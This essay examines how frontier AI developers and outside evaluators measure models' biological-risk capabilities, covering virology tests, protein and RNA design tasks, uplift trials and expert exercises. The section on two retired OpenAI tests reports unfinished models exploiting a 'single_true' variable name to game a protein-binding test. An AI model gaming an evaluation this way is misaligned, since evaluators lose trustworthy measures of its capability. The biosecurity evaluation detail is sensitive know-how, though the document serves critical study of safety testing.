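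The threshold at the time was worded much like today's CB-1. Anthropic concluded it could "no longer confidently rule out" that Opus 4 had reached it, and introduced stronger safeguards as a precaution. Because the company already places its recent models above CB-1, a higher score on a written virology test would not change that judgement.

Recent Claude models do about as well as OpenAI's. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) includes a chart of VCT scores with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra at the top. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61%, excluding refusals.

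The layout of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the safety report for one of the Gemini 4 models, suggests that Google treats fixed sets of questions as supporting evidence and bases its judgement mainly on other work. The section on "additional static evaluations" is about a page long and follows some five pages on whether the model has reached the critical capability level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

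### What expert-level answers mean for a beginner

Models now outscore virologists on the VCT, a test that virologists wrote. When it came out in 2025, the leading model already outperformed 94% of the experts, even on questions within their own specialities. Test-taking tricks don't seem to explain the scores, since GPT-6.2 Astra did equally well on a version that SecureBio had revised to resist shortcuts. Until recently, a beginner who wanted this kind of advice had to find a specialist willing to give it, who might well ask what it was for. A model will answer follow-up questions at any hour and costs very little to use. People who take the scores at face value conclude that anyone who can get past the safeguards now has access to expert-level advice.

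Others doubt that the scores are good evidence of what a beginner could do. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) asked whether developers had strong evidence that models could help amateurs develop biological weapons. Their Epoch AI survey of eight developers found that the most common evidence was publicly described benchmarks, which saturated quickly, with "uncertain implications for biorisk".

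One reason for doubt is that every question gives the model an expert's account of the problem. The question's writer has already noticed that something went wrong and picked out the details that matter. A beginner may leave out the decisive detail, or not realise for a week that the experiment has failed. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, argues similarly that benchmarks built on charts and images from scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of daily laboratory work, where pictures are unclear and observations conflict. It introduced BioBasicsBench, a set of 100 routine tasks that use raw experimental data.

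The 36 virologists averaged 22% on the VCT, yet presumably nearly all of them can do competent laboratory work. Much of their competence must therefore come from things the test doesn't measure, such as manual skill or the habit of running controls and repeating doubtful results. A model can outscore them without being able to pass any of that on to its user.

These objections are weaker if the user works with the model well. The model can prompt the user for missing details or a photograph, and a beginner whose first attempt fails can report the result and try again. The written tests allow none of this, so they could understate the help that a patient user would get. They could also overstate it, because a beginner can't easily tell which half of Astra's answers is correct.

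The scores are good evidence that a model can supply the advice, but weak evidence that a beginner could act on it. OpenAI and Anthropic have both taken precautions because of this uncertainty. OpenAI applied its High safeguards to the earlier ChatGPT agent while stating that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It also describes Astra's High rating as precautionary. This is a sensible way to use the tests, because a model that passes needs further study, while one that fails them all, with its refusals properly accounted for, would probably be a poor laboratory adviser.

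The best evidence on the dispute would come from trials in which some beginners use a model, others use only ordinary resources, and both groups carry out harmless laboratory work. OpenAI accepts that further studies of this kind could change its conclusion about Astra. The trials would be more informative if they compared several models with different VCT scores, because they could show whether beginners do better laboratory work with higher-scoring models.

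Simulations can't replace trials in which beginners do real laboratory work with a model's help. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a simulation by Sequitur Research, which gave GPT-6.2 Astra a genetic-engineering project on harmless organisms that would take several weeks in a real laboratory. The model had to design the experiment, operate simulated instruments, recover from mistakes and interpret the data without further guidance. This tests far more of the work than a written question does. But the simulation included no beginners and assumed an advanced, well-resourced facility, and OpenAI has not yet decided what result would be concerning. If beginners using a model with high written-test scores did no better in the laboratory than beginners using an older, low-scoring one, the written tests would be measuring something other than the obstacle OpenAI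 has in mind.

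## Biological prediction and design tasks scored against laboratory data

Every question in the written tests had an answer that some scientist already knew. The higher thresholds, Anthropic's CB-2 and OpenAI's Critical, however, concern experts who want to make something new. These experts have read the papers and know the laboratory routine, but can't tell which of many untried designs will work. OpenAI considers creative ideas and the design of new pathogens to be among the main obstacles at the Critical level, and all the Critical tests in its September card concern prediction or design.

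Protein design is hard partly because there are so many possible variants. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 kinds, and swapping one of them can improve the protein, break it or make no difference. A chain of 735 amino acids has 13,965 variants with one swap and about 97 million with two. A laboratory can make and measure only a tiny share of these, so a model that picked out the promising ones in advance would save a lot of trial and error.

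Testing this skill on a dangerous virus would mean making dangerous variants to check the model's predictions. Developers therefore use proxy tasks, mostly with harmless proteins and viruses. They ask the model to predict unpublished laboratory measurements, which reduces the risk that it saw the answers in training. Such contamination is a concern with protein data. Ouyang's *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning* tested whether Mythos 5.1 could work out a protein's shape as a human expert would, and concluded that the model relied mostly on recall.

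### Ranking variants of a gene-therapy virus

Adeno-associated virus (AAV) causes no disease, and gene therapies use its shell, called a capsid, to carry DNA into patients' cells. According to slides from Dyno Therapeutics, a company that designs capsids, the capsid consists of 60 copies of a protein about 735 amino acids long. The protein has to fold, the copies have to assemble, and the finished capsid has to reach the right cells and deliver its DNA. OpenAI and Anthropic both use Dyno's data to test whether a model can predict the assembly step.

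OpenAI gives the model 5,000 variants with a laboratory measurement for each, and asks it to predict the measurements for 1,100 others. Each measurement shows how well the variant packages DNA compared with AAV9, a natural form of the virus, on a logarithmic scale where 0 means equally well, 1 means twice as well, and −1 means half as well. The model can write and run Python code and search the web. It also receives a numerical summary of each sequence from ESM, a family of language models trained on large collections of protein sequences rather than text.

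The score is Spearman's rank correlation, which considers only the order of the variants. The testers rank them from best to worst by the model's predictions and again by the real measurements. If *d* is the difference between a variant's two places and *n* is the number of variants, then, when there are no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

If the true order of five variants is 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and the model swaps the first two and the last two, four variants are each one place out of position. Σ*d*² is then 4, and the score is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one scores about 0.

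A simple method based on ESM-2, a freely available member of the ESM family, scored 0.288. GPT-6 Astra scored 0.528, almost the same as the older GPT-5.6 Sol (0.529), and OpenAI's threshold is 0.600. If the predictions and measurements roughly follow a bell curve, the ESM-2 method would pick the better of two random variants about 60% of the time, Astra about 68%, and a model at the threshold about 71%.

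With 1,100 variants, the standard error is about 0.02, so Astra's shortfall of 0.07 is probably not due to which variants were in the test. It is much less clear that the real danger begins between 68% and 71%. OpenAI calls the threshold preliminary and bases it on advice from its own staff and outside experts.

ESM-2 is also an easy baseline to beat. *AAVGen* (2026) describes how gene-therapy researchers already train specialised models on measured sequences to predict which capsids will work. For an expert who can do that, a general model adds little unless it outperforms the specialised one or makes the job much quicker.

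### Anthropic's version of the same task

Anthropic tested Mythos 5 on about the same number of unpublished Dyno sequences, but without any measurements to learn from. The model had to give the probability that each variant's shell would assemble, and it could submit only once.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Variants to predict | 1,100 | 1,000 |
| Measured examples from the same dataset | 5,000 | none |
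| Computer | no graphics processor | one H100 graphics processor |
| Internet | web search | none |
| Score | rank correlation | AUROC |
| Level of concern | 0.600 | better than ESM-2 by reasoning alone |
| Outcome | Astra below it | Mythos 5 above it |

AUROC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen working shell than to a randomly chosen failed one, so guessing scores 0.5. Anthropic ran the test under five conditions. In the simplest, the model had only its own knowledge and general programming tools. In another, it also had the protein language model ESM-2. In the other three, it had to train its own protein language model on measurements of a different type of AAV, a general protein database, or both.

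Mythos 5 had the highest median score of any Claude model in every condition, and it beat ESM-2 by reasoning alone. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it cited this as an example of the growing scientific ability that led it to pass most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8. It argued that the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. Anthropic later eased the restriction.

The system card reports that every Claude model since Sonnet 4.6, including Opus 4.8, had beaten ESM-2, so that result does not explain the choice of fallback. The models differed more when they had data from the other type of AAV, from which a model can learn the wrong rules. Opus 4.8 and several other Claude models then did worse than they had by reasoning alone or worse than ESM-2, while Mythos 5 did neither.

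Anthropic interprets this steadiness as better scientific judgement. The model could also have stayed steady because it made less use of all data, good or bad, in which case it would do badly where the data were good. Mythos 5's results on an RNA task, where it had to learn from the data supplied, count against that explanation.

The two companies' conclusions differ less than their reactions. Neither placed its model above its higher threshold, though Anthropic put Mythos 5 near the border and listed the AAV result among its strongest evidence for CB-2. The reactions differ in large part because the companies set different standards for a notable score. Astra's score is nearly double that of ESM-2, so it would have looked notable by Anthropic's standard, although Astra had 5,000 measured examples to learn from. The published results don't show whether Mythos 5 would reach 0.600 on OpenAI's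 version.

### Protein function, cell entry and evolving viruses

OpenAI introduced three more tests with Astra, all based on unpublished experiments.

One task uses SHP2, a well-studied human protein. Velocity Bio, a company that makes tests for drug discovery, had measured the activity of 411 versions of the protein, each with a single amino acid changed. The model is given the measurements for about half of the versions and predicts the rest. OpenAI did not ask for predictions on the best-known mutations, because information about them could have been in a model's training data. The score is R², the share of the variation in the measurements that the predictions account for. A model that predicted the average every time would score about 0.

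The cell-entry test comes from academic researchers who measured how well the entry proteins of three newly described bat coronaviruses worked with a receptor (a protein on the surface of cells) from each of 35 mammal species. The experiment used test particles that couldn't reproduce, and it introduced no new mutations. The model predicts and ranks measurements it hasn't seen.

For the evolution test, another set of researchers grew phages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, for 30 days alongside bacterial DNA that was also evolving, and sequenced both daily. At each checkpoint, the model receives the data so far and estimates how likely each possible mutation is to appear next. Its score is the negative log-likelihood, which falls as the model assigns more probability to the mutations that appeared.

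| Test | Threshold | GPT-6 Astra | Helpful-only model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP2 function (R²) | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Cell entry (composite score) | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Phage evolution (lower is better) | 9.40 | 13.13 | 12.58 |

All the results are well short of the thresholds. The helpful-only model did about as well as Astra, so refusals don't explain the shortfall. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms and averages over mutations, Astra would have had to give the real mutations about 40 times as much probability to reach the phage threshold.

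Most thresholds for the written tests come from the scores of scientists who took them. For these three, OpenAI surveyed 14 outside experts and held several rounds of internal discussion. It says setting the thresholds was difficult but does not report how much the experts disagreed. Only the phage threshold also draws on a calculated baseline, which used mutations that kept recurring in other runs of the experiment. Astra was apparently given only the run it was predicting. If so, the baseline used helpful information that Astra did not have, so scoring below it is weaker evidence that Astra lacks the ability.

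Laboratory measurements are also noisy, so even a perfect understanding of SHP2 wouldn't produce a perfect score. If repeated measurements of the same variants had a correlation of 0.8, the highest R² anyone could expect would be about 0.8, and a threshold of 0.60 would be three-quarters of that maximum. The card includes no estimate of this noise for any of the tests.

### Designing RNA

An expert wants the model to make predictions and also to propose something that works. Anthropic tests both abilities with RNA, a chemical relative of DNA. Dyno supplies a set of RNA sequences, each with a number that reflects an experimental measurement, and doesn't tell the model what was measured. The model has to predict the numbers for other sequences and then design new sequences that would score as high as possible.

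Unlike the AAV task, this one has a human baseline. Since 2018, Dyno has given it to 57 people from the top of the American job market for machine learning in biology, who had two to three hours to complete it. Each model made eight attempts, with two hours of tool use and a million tokens per attempt. Some critics consider these limits too low. Anthropic treats a result as notable if the model's average score beats 75% of the people, and sets a second threshold at the best person's score.

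Mythos 5 passed the first threshold on both prediction and design. Its average prediction score also beat 90% of the people, and one of its eight design attempts beat the best person's. Anthropic concluded that the model matches top performers in that job market on tasks of this length.

In another experiment, Anthropic gave the models eight graded reports from earlier attempts by Mythos Preview, along with more time and tokens. Mythos 5 then produced better designs and became better at predicting which sequences would score highest, but not at ranking the whole set. Real design projects also proceed in rounds, so this is perhaps the more relevant result. However, the extra time and tokens may account for some of the gain.

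Anthropic doesn't explain how Dyno determines the true value of a sequence nobody had made before. Dyno could make and measure each one, but estimating the value with a computer model would be much quicker. If Dyno did that, a high design score would show only that the model rated the sequence highly.

### Protein binders and three ways to count success

A binder is a small protein that attaches tightly to a chosen target, such as a molecule that a drug is meant to block. Anthropic's November table reports scores for designing binders from scratch in 24 hours. Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1%, Mythos 5.1 scored 79.1% and Opus 5.5 without safeguards scored 82.6%. The table does not define success, so these scores are hard to interpret.

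The company's laboratory results show how much. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry*, from August, describes campaigns in which Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 designed binders for 15 targets. Outside laboratories made every design and measured whether it attached. The technical paper by Anthropic reports that 354 of the 1,320 designs did. There are at least three ways to state the outcome:

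- 27% of all designs bound
- 49% of the designs that the models had ranked highest bound
- the models succeeded against 14 of the 15 targets, or 93%.

The 85.1% in the November table is unlikely to be the share of all designs that bound, since that would be more than triple the August rate. It could be an average over targets, or it could come from a structure-prediction program rather than a laboratory test. Readers can't tell from the table which it is.

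The laboratory campaigns are still the most direct evidence that a model can design something that works, because they measured the proteins themselves and the model worked on its own from a single set of written instructions. But Claude relied on specialised open-source programs to generate the designs. It chose among their outputs and ranked them mainly by other programs' confidence scores for whether the two proteins would fit together. According to Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026), the models could spend up to $10,000 per target on computing, which is more than most protein designers can afford.

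### Two tests that OpenAI retired

With Astra, OpenAI reported two older Critical tests for the last time and explained what was wrong with them.

In the protein-binding test, the model saw five similar candidate binders for the same site on a target protein. Structure-prediction software rated all five highly, but only one had bound in the laboratory. The model had to identify the true binders without being told how many there were. OpenAI read the transcripts and found that some unfinished versions of the model had worked out that there was only one, because a variable name in the test environment contained "single_true".

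If the model has to name the exact set of binders, the clue that there is only one raises the chance of a correct random guess from about 3% (one of the 31 sets that five candidates can form) to 20%. Astra and the helpful-only model both scored 0.0%, against a threshold of 30%. On this reading of the rules, Astra can't have been picking one candidate at random each time. It must usually have picked several or none, so its score may reflect how many candidates it picked more than how well it could predict binding.

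In the other test, Astra designed stretches of DNA to attract transcription factors, proteins that switch genes on and off. OpenAI compared its designs with those of Ledidi, a free design program, on 550 tasks. Astra beat Ledidi on 11.27% of them, below the threshold of 90%. OpenAI judged the designs with a predictive model called BPNet, not with laboratory measurements. Because BPNet makes mistakes, OpenAI worried that a better score might come from copying those mistakes and not from a better grasp of biology.

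Both faults would mostly have made a model look more capable than it was. Astra still fell far short on both tests, so the faults don't cast doubt on the decision to place it below Critical. They would have mattered more with a stronger model, because a pass might have been very weak evidence of capability.

### From a harmless task to a dangerous one

Anthropic describes its AAV and RNA tasks as early indicators of design ability that are "necessary but insufficient". If so, failing them is more informative than passing. A model that sees half the measurements for a familiar protein and still predicts the rest poorly is unlikely to design a new pathogen by itself, and OpenAI makes roughly this argument about SHP2. A model that passes has still not been tested on most of the work of designing a pathogen. Anthropic calls shell assembly the simplest viral trait to predict in this setting, and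 a shell that assembles may never reach the right cell.

Inferring limited capability from a model's failure works best when the model acts alone. An expert with a specialised prediction program doesn't need a chatbot to make predictions, but may want it to choose the program, run it and fix what goes wrong. Claude did all of this in the binder campaigns. OpenAI partly allows for such help by supplying protein models in the phage test, but a low prediction score doesn't rule out substantial help with design.

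It is also uncertain whether these tasks measure one general skill that would carry over to a dangerous task. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra, the SHP2 score rose from 0.30 to 0.40, while the AAV and cell-entry scores hardly changed. Two models are too few to tell. But if progress on one harmless task is weak evidence of progress on another, it is even weaker evidence of progress on a task that nobody can test. Developers could safely check part of the inference from harmless tasks to dangerous ones by testing whether scores on the short tasks predict how well a model does in a complete, harmless design project that ends with laboratory results.

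None of these tasks tests whether a model can think of a promising approach. Experts who worked with Mythos 5 found it weak at this, which was one of Anthropic's main reasons for placing the model below CB-2. Turner quotes two exploratory tests from OpenAI's November card that come closer to measuring this ability. In EUREKA-Bench, the model invents a method for a prediction problem in biology, and the method's novelty is graded separately from its accuracy. In Bio-Probe, the model estimates how likely an experiment is to support a given hypothesis. The test uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics, so a model would need about 15 correct predictions before luck became an unlikely explanation.

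## Studies of people working with the models

In the biology tests so far, the model worked alone, but the thresholds are about people. CB-1 and OpenAI's High level are about helping people who have basic training, and CB-2 is about replacing a world-leading specialist. Researchers therefore also study people working with the models, using a different design for each kind of threshold.

Researchers usually study beginners with a controlled uplift trial. They give two groups the same task. One group can use the model and the internet, while the other can use only the internet. If the researchers assign people at random, the groups should be alike on average, so a large difference in results is probably due to the model.

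Anthropic has specialists spend 16 hours working on a hard research problem with the model. Independent graders judge what they produce and estimate how long the work would have taken without the model. No comparison group does the task without it, presumably because few world-leading specialists are available.

### Beginners writing plans

In 2025 Anthropic ran an uplift trial with Claude Opus 4 in which people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who used the model scored 2.53 times as high as those who didn't. The trial was part of the evidence for giving Opus 4 stronger safeguards.

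It's hard to tell from a ratio like this how good the plans were. If the graders marked them out of a fixed total, the group without the model can't have averaged more than about 40%, because the other group would then have averaged over 100%. But scores rising from 10% to 25% or from 39% to 99% would both be about a 2.5-fold increase, and only the second would mean that beginners were writing nearly complete plans.

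Anthropic has continued to run trials on paper. In June 2026, it had ten chemists with doctorates work separately on a scenario involving a novel chemical agent, seven with Mythos 5 and three with only the internet. Anthropic described the model's help as significant, but with three people in the comparison group, one unusually weak chemist could account for much of the difference.

### 153 beginners in a laboratory

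*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative trial so far, which took place in a real laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area, none with more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. About four-fifths were undergraduates, and half studied a biological subject. The team randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

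Between June and August 2025, the participants could attend 39 sessions of four hours each. They had five harmless tasks:

- measuring small volumes of liquid accurately
- keeping human cells alive and growing
- assembling pieces of DNA
- producing AAV, the gene-therapy virus
- measuring RNA.

The cell, DNA and virus tasks together are proxies for the central steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Before the trial began, the team registered completion of all three as the trial's main outcome.

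The researchers gave participants goals but no procedures. Participants had to work out which materials they needed from a list that included irrelevant ones, and they could try each task as often as they liked. Before assigning the groups, the researchers spent four hours teaching participants how to use language models. The only other training covered laboratory safety. The researchers blocked email and messaging so that participants couldn't ask an expert.

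The model group could use any current model from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, with the safety classifiers off. GPT-5 became available for the last two weeks. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each one came from.

| Outcome | With models | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell, DNA and virus tasks all completed | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
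| Cell task, all participants | 53 of 77 (68.8%) | 42 of 76 (55.3%) | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.60) |
| Cell task, regular attenders | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 1.28 (1.02 to 1.60) |

Hong and colleagues published the interval in the top row. The other two intervals come from applying a standard approximation to the counts.

The model group did slightly worse on the main outcome, but so few people finished that the result is nearly uninformative. The interval ranges from the models cutting the success rate by three-quarters to multiplying it by more than two and a half. It includes the 2.53-fold gain from Anthropic's planning trial, although a ratio of marks isn't really comparable to a ratio of completed experiments.

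Hong and colleagues had expected far more people to finish. They planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would succeed. Subject experts and skilled forecasters, surveyed separately, predicted 12% and 27%. At the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By the usual formula, a trial with an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% would need around 300 people in each group, about four times as many as this trial had.

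The cell task provides better evidence because more than half of the participants completed it. The model group's success rate was about 13 percentage points higher, and the group completed the task about six days sooner. Among all participants, the difference in success narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. It met the standard among those who attended regularly, but the team tested four tasks, and the chance that at least one would produce a result this strong by luck is about 10%.

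After seeing how few people had finished, the team also combined the results from all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that a beginner with a language model would be 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind as a beginner without one, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. The team broke four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the group with the language model had a higher completion rate on every step except the last step of the DNA task.

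The most plausible reading is that the model helped modestly. The model group did better on most measures, including the ones with the most data, but a very large effect on a typical task would probably have been visible even in a trial of this size.

### Why the plans and the experiments gave different answers

Part of the difference between the written-plan and laboratory results comes from the scoring. A grader can give a written plan marks for each sound element even if the plan as a whole would fail. The laboratory trial's main outcome gave no credit for completing only two of the three tasks. The models looked more useful when Hong and colleagues counted steps, which is closer to how a plan is graded.

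The studies also covered different parts of the work. Anthropic's participants planned how to acquire a weapon, whereas Hong and colleagues supplied the building, equipment and materials for the experiments. Both results would be correct if a model helped a lot with planning but little with experiments.

A model can write most of a plan, and the user can hand it in without fully understanding it. In the laboratory, the user has to carry out the model's advice, and mistakes in that advice have consequences. The DNA task required participants to choose the right pieces and materials, and the models often got these wrong. The model group submitted its first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but the two groups' requests were correct about equally often. An expert might have noticed the mistakes, but a beginner has little to check the model's answers against.

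Some of the necessary knowledge is also easier to show than to describe. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. Videos can show how to work without contaminating a sample, or what healthy cells look like. The models could examine photographs, but 40% of the model group never uploaded one.

The beginners may have used the models badly, and four hours of training may not have been enough. If so, the trial underestimates what a more skilled user could achieve. But the people who used the models most did no better on the cell task than those who used them least, so more use alone wouldn't have solved the problem.

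These results weaken the case for taking written test scores at face value. Hong and colleagues had chosen the models partly for their scores on the Virology Capabilities Test and ProtocolQA. The models could already outscore most virologists on written tests, but they gave beginners at best a modest advantage in the laboratory.

In the internet group, 55% of people kept cells alive with neither a teacher nor a model, although this was expected to be hard to learn without a teacher. The need for knowledge that people gain only through lab work, which OpenAI sees as an obstacle, may therefore be smaller than expected for some tasks. Success on the DNA and virus tasks, however, was much rarer than the team had planned for.

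### How far the result applies to newer models

Participants in the trial mostly used models that were current in June 2025, more than 16 months before Mythos 5.2 came out. Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026, six months after the last session, and warned against treating the results as an estimate of the worst case.

Newer models have probably improved most on the kind of mistake that spoiled the DNA task, because they can check a sequence with software before answering. Hong and colleagues mention a specialised biology system that already makes far fewer of these errors. Better models can't steady a user's hands, though they may be better at using a photograph to work out what went wrong. Today's models might therefore help beginners much more, but we can't tell how much from the 2025 trial.

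Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 still made occasional outright mistakes when experts probed it in June 2026, and that these would be catastrophic if nobody caught them. The September card for Mythos 5.1 found that users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while others carried the errors into their plans. Beginners are more likely to be in the second group.

### Specialists and generalists with Mythos 5

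The June expert exercise tested whether a model could make up for missing specialist knowledge. Anthropic paired each of six biologists with a person skilled at using language models, and gave the pairs 16 hours to design a way to protect crops from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease, two of them at a world-leading level, and the other three were general microbiologists. The task was defensive, so it could test advanced research skills without asking anyone to design a weapon.

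Two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. Anthropic took this as a sign that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage, and considered the exercise its strongest piece of evidence that Mythos 5 might have CB-2 capabilities.

Six teams are too few to show that the model cancels the advantage of expertise. If expertise made no difference, generalist teams would take the top two places one time in five. More importantly, no team worked without the model, so nobody knows whether the specialists would have done better than the generalists in 16 hours without it.

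When Anthropic repeated the exercise for Mythos 5.1 with two specialists and three generalists, the specialists scored slightly higher. The graders still couldn't reliably tell the specialists' work from the generalists', and the best generalist team outscored one of the specialist teams on every measure. Specialists noticed things that the model missed, such as a trade-off between several resistance genes that act on connected pathways. The order of the groups changed although the newer model was slightly more capable, as one would expect if the gap between the groups was small and the scores were noisy.

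### The exercise with Mythos 5.2

For Mythos 5.2, the exercise used two new scenarios with 16 participants each, one about bacteriophages and one about rare earths, a group of metals used in electronics. In the passages of the system card that Mowshowitz quotes, graders estimated that reproducing the reports without Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days. The corresponding estimate for Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had released seven weeks earlier, was 8.4 days. Thirteen participants in the bacteriophage scenario and 14 in the rare-earth scenario said they couldn't have completed the task in 16 hours without the model.

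The reports were much weaker as plans. The best one came from a team of phage experts, and no report so far had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model cited papers that were only loosely relevant and overestimated the novelty of ideas that differed little from existing work. Anthropic concluded that the model was very good at reviewing literature and analysing data but poor at judging which ideas were new and which technical details mattered.

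The low feasibility scores fit Anthropic's decision to place the model below CB-2, since a team seeking a world-leading specialist's help needs a plan that would work. The scores would be easier to interpret if some specialists had attempted the task alone. Perhaps nobody could write a feasible plan for these problems in 16 hours, in which case the scores partly reflect the task's difficulty and the time limit.

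The participants' statements that they couldn't have done the work in 16 hours without the model are weaker evidence than they seem. If the graders are right that the work takes 15 days, few people would think they could do it in two. The statements also don't show how much the model contributed, because they would be equally true of a task that takes 20 hours alone and one that takes a year.

### Why 72.5 days and 15 days are different measures

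In the Mythos 5 exercise, the graders' estimates ranged from 40 to 95 working days and averaged 72.5. The lower figure of 15 days for Mythos 5.2 does not necessarily mean that the newer model saves much less time.

| | Mythos 5 | Mythos 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Task | protecting crops from an engineered disease | bacteriophage and rare-earth scenarios |
| Time allowed | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| What people would do without | all AI tools | Mythos 5.2 |
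| Estimated time | 72.5 working days | 15 working days |
| Estimate divided by two eight-hour days | about 36 | 7.5 |

The tasks differ, and a plan for protecting crops may involve more work. The comparison also seems to have changed. The June estimate was for people without AI tools, while the wording of the November estimate could include people using an older model, who would work faster. Reproducing an existing report could also take less time than writing one from scratch, if the graders understood the question that way.

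The comparison between Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 is safer, because Anthropic makes it directly and appears to use the same kind of estimate for both. It implies that the newer model's reports contained nearly twice as much work. But the graders estimated time, and a long report can take weeks to reproduce and still not work. If the number of days rises while feasibility stays at 3 or below, the model may mostly be producing more material.

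### Small groups and personal judgement

The expert exercises depend on the opinions of a handful of people, a weakness that outside reviewers have also criticised. Those opinions can differ widely. Anthropic asked three chemistry experts who tested Mythos 5.1 to rate its help from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or simple web search) to 4 (the rare insights of a world-leading expert). Two gave it a 3, the level of a knowledgeable specialist, and the other gave it a 0, so the average of 2 matches none of their ratings.

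It also matters who does the grading. Experts who developed catastrophic scenarios with Mythos 5 rated their own scenarios as largely feasible. In another trial with the same model, Anthropic had five three-person teams of non-specialists write plans, and close examination found critical gaps in all of them. The two trials involved different people and tasks, but an author's own rating of a plan is weaker evidence than someone else's attempt to find its flaws.

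It is even harder to estimate what would have happened without the model, and the laboratory trial gives reasons to distrust such estimates. Experts and forecasters who thought carefully about the trial predicted that the models would more than double the success rate, and they overestimated how many people would finish in both groups. Over the weeks, people in the internet group became more convinced that a model would have helped them, while those who had a model became less convinced that it helped.

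A control group avoids these problems but takes time that developers rarely have. The laboratory sessions ran for eight weeks, longer than the seven weeks between the releases of Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2. Anthropic can fit a 16-hour exercise in before a release. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), those who tested the model before release included Frontier Design, an outside company that had worked on the crop exercise. Anthropic may skip its uplift trials for models that don't advance the frontier.

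Mowshowitz doubts that the expert exercise would give warning of a sudden improvement, which might come when somebody finds a way around the models' usual failures. The worry is reasonable, because a few teams working for two days are unlikely to find the best way of using a new model, and a determined group would have months.

### Why the studies are still worth running

Only studies like these measure what a person and a model can do together, which is what the thresholds describe. The laboratory trial found both the wrong DNA sequences and the beginners' preference for videos, neither of which a benchmark score would have shown.

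The most valuable results of the expert exercises are arguably the descriptions of how the models fail, such as making optimistic first plans and tending to return to the same design. Developers can check whether the next model fails in the same ways. The estimates in days are more useful for comparing successive models than for measuring how much one model helps, provided that the tasks and graders stay the same, because a grader who tends to overestimate will do so for both.

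Fairly small changes would improve both designs. In the expert exercise, even two or three teams working without the model, or with an older one, would give the graders a baseline. Trials with beginners could focus on tasks that a fair number of people complete. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from the 55% success rate on the cell task to 75%, a trial would need about 85 people per group, not much more than Hong and colleagues recruited. Researchers could repeat the trial with each generation of models, and the internet group's results would go out of date much more slowly than the model group's.

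## Tests by outside evaluators

Anthropic and OpenAI designed or commissioned many of the tests described so far, ran them on models they were about to sell, and decided which results to publish. Outside evaluators have less to gain from impressive or reassuring scores. Two non-profits, SecureBio and METR, test many of these models before release. SecureBio, which wrote the virology test that OpenAI uses, covers biology. METR mainly examines whether a model could automate AI research and development (AI R&D), which might make AI advance faster than developers can keep it safe.

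### What evaluators receive and what they may publish

Before release, an evaluator can test only what the developer agrees to share, usually for a week or two. From 2 to 9 April 2026, SecureBio had access to two snapshots of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 saved at different points in its development. METR had ten business days with Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 (METR, 2026) and ten with Opus 5.5 (METR's summary for that model, 2026).

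A snapshot can differ from the released model. SecureBio received several snapshots of GPT-5.6 Sol and reported results for the one OpenAI described as representative of the launch version. METR (2026) dates its observations on Mythos 5.2 to 23 September, nearly seven weeks before the release, and calls the snapshot "Model 3 Early" in another report.

The evaluator also needs access to the model without its two layers of safeguards, filters and refusal training. OpenAI disabled its filters for the GPT-5.5 tests, but both snapshots still had their refusal training. On a set of protein-design tasks, the model refused so often that SecureBio could conclude little. Sometimes the model said it wouldn't help and then solved part of the task anyway, which makes even counting the refusals difficult. For GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also supplied a helpful-only version.

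Some evaluators get information about a model as well as access to it. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic let METR see the model's reasoning, shared scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire and made a staff member available for an interview. METR based its assessment mainly on this material and on what it knew about earlier models, and used its own tests as a supplement.

METR does this work for Anthropic under an unpaid agreement, so it can't lose a fee by reporting unwelcome results, but it depends on Anthropic for access to the next model. METR drafts a summary, Anthropic can review and edit it, and METR approves the final text, which Anthropic publishes in the system card. OpenAI's terms were stricter when METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in 2025. METR worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. SecureBio had more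 freedom in how it tested GPT-5.6 Sol. According to its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, OpenAI suggested ways to get the model's best performance, but SecureBio kept control of its methods.

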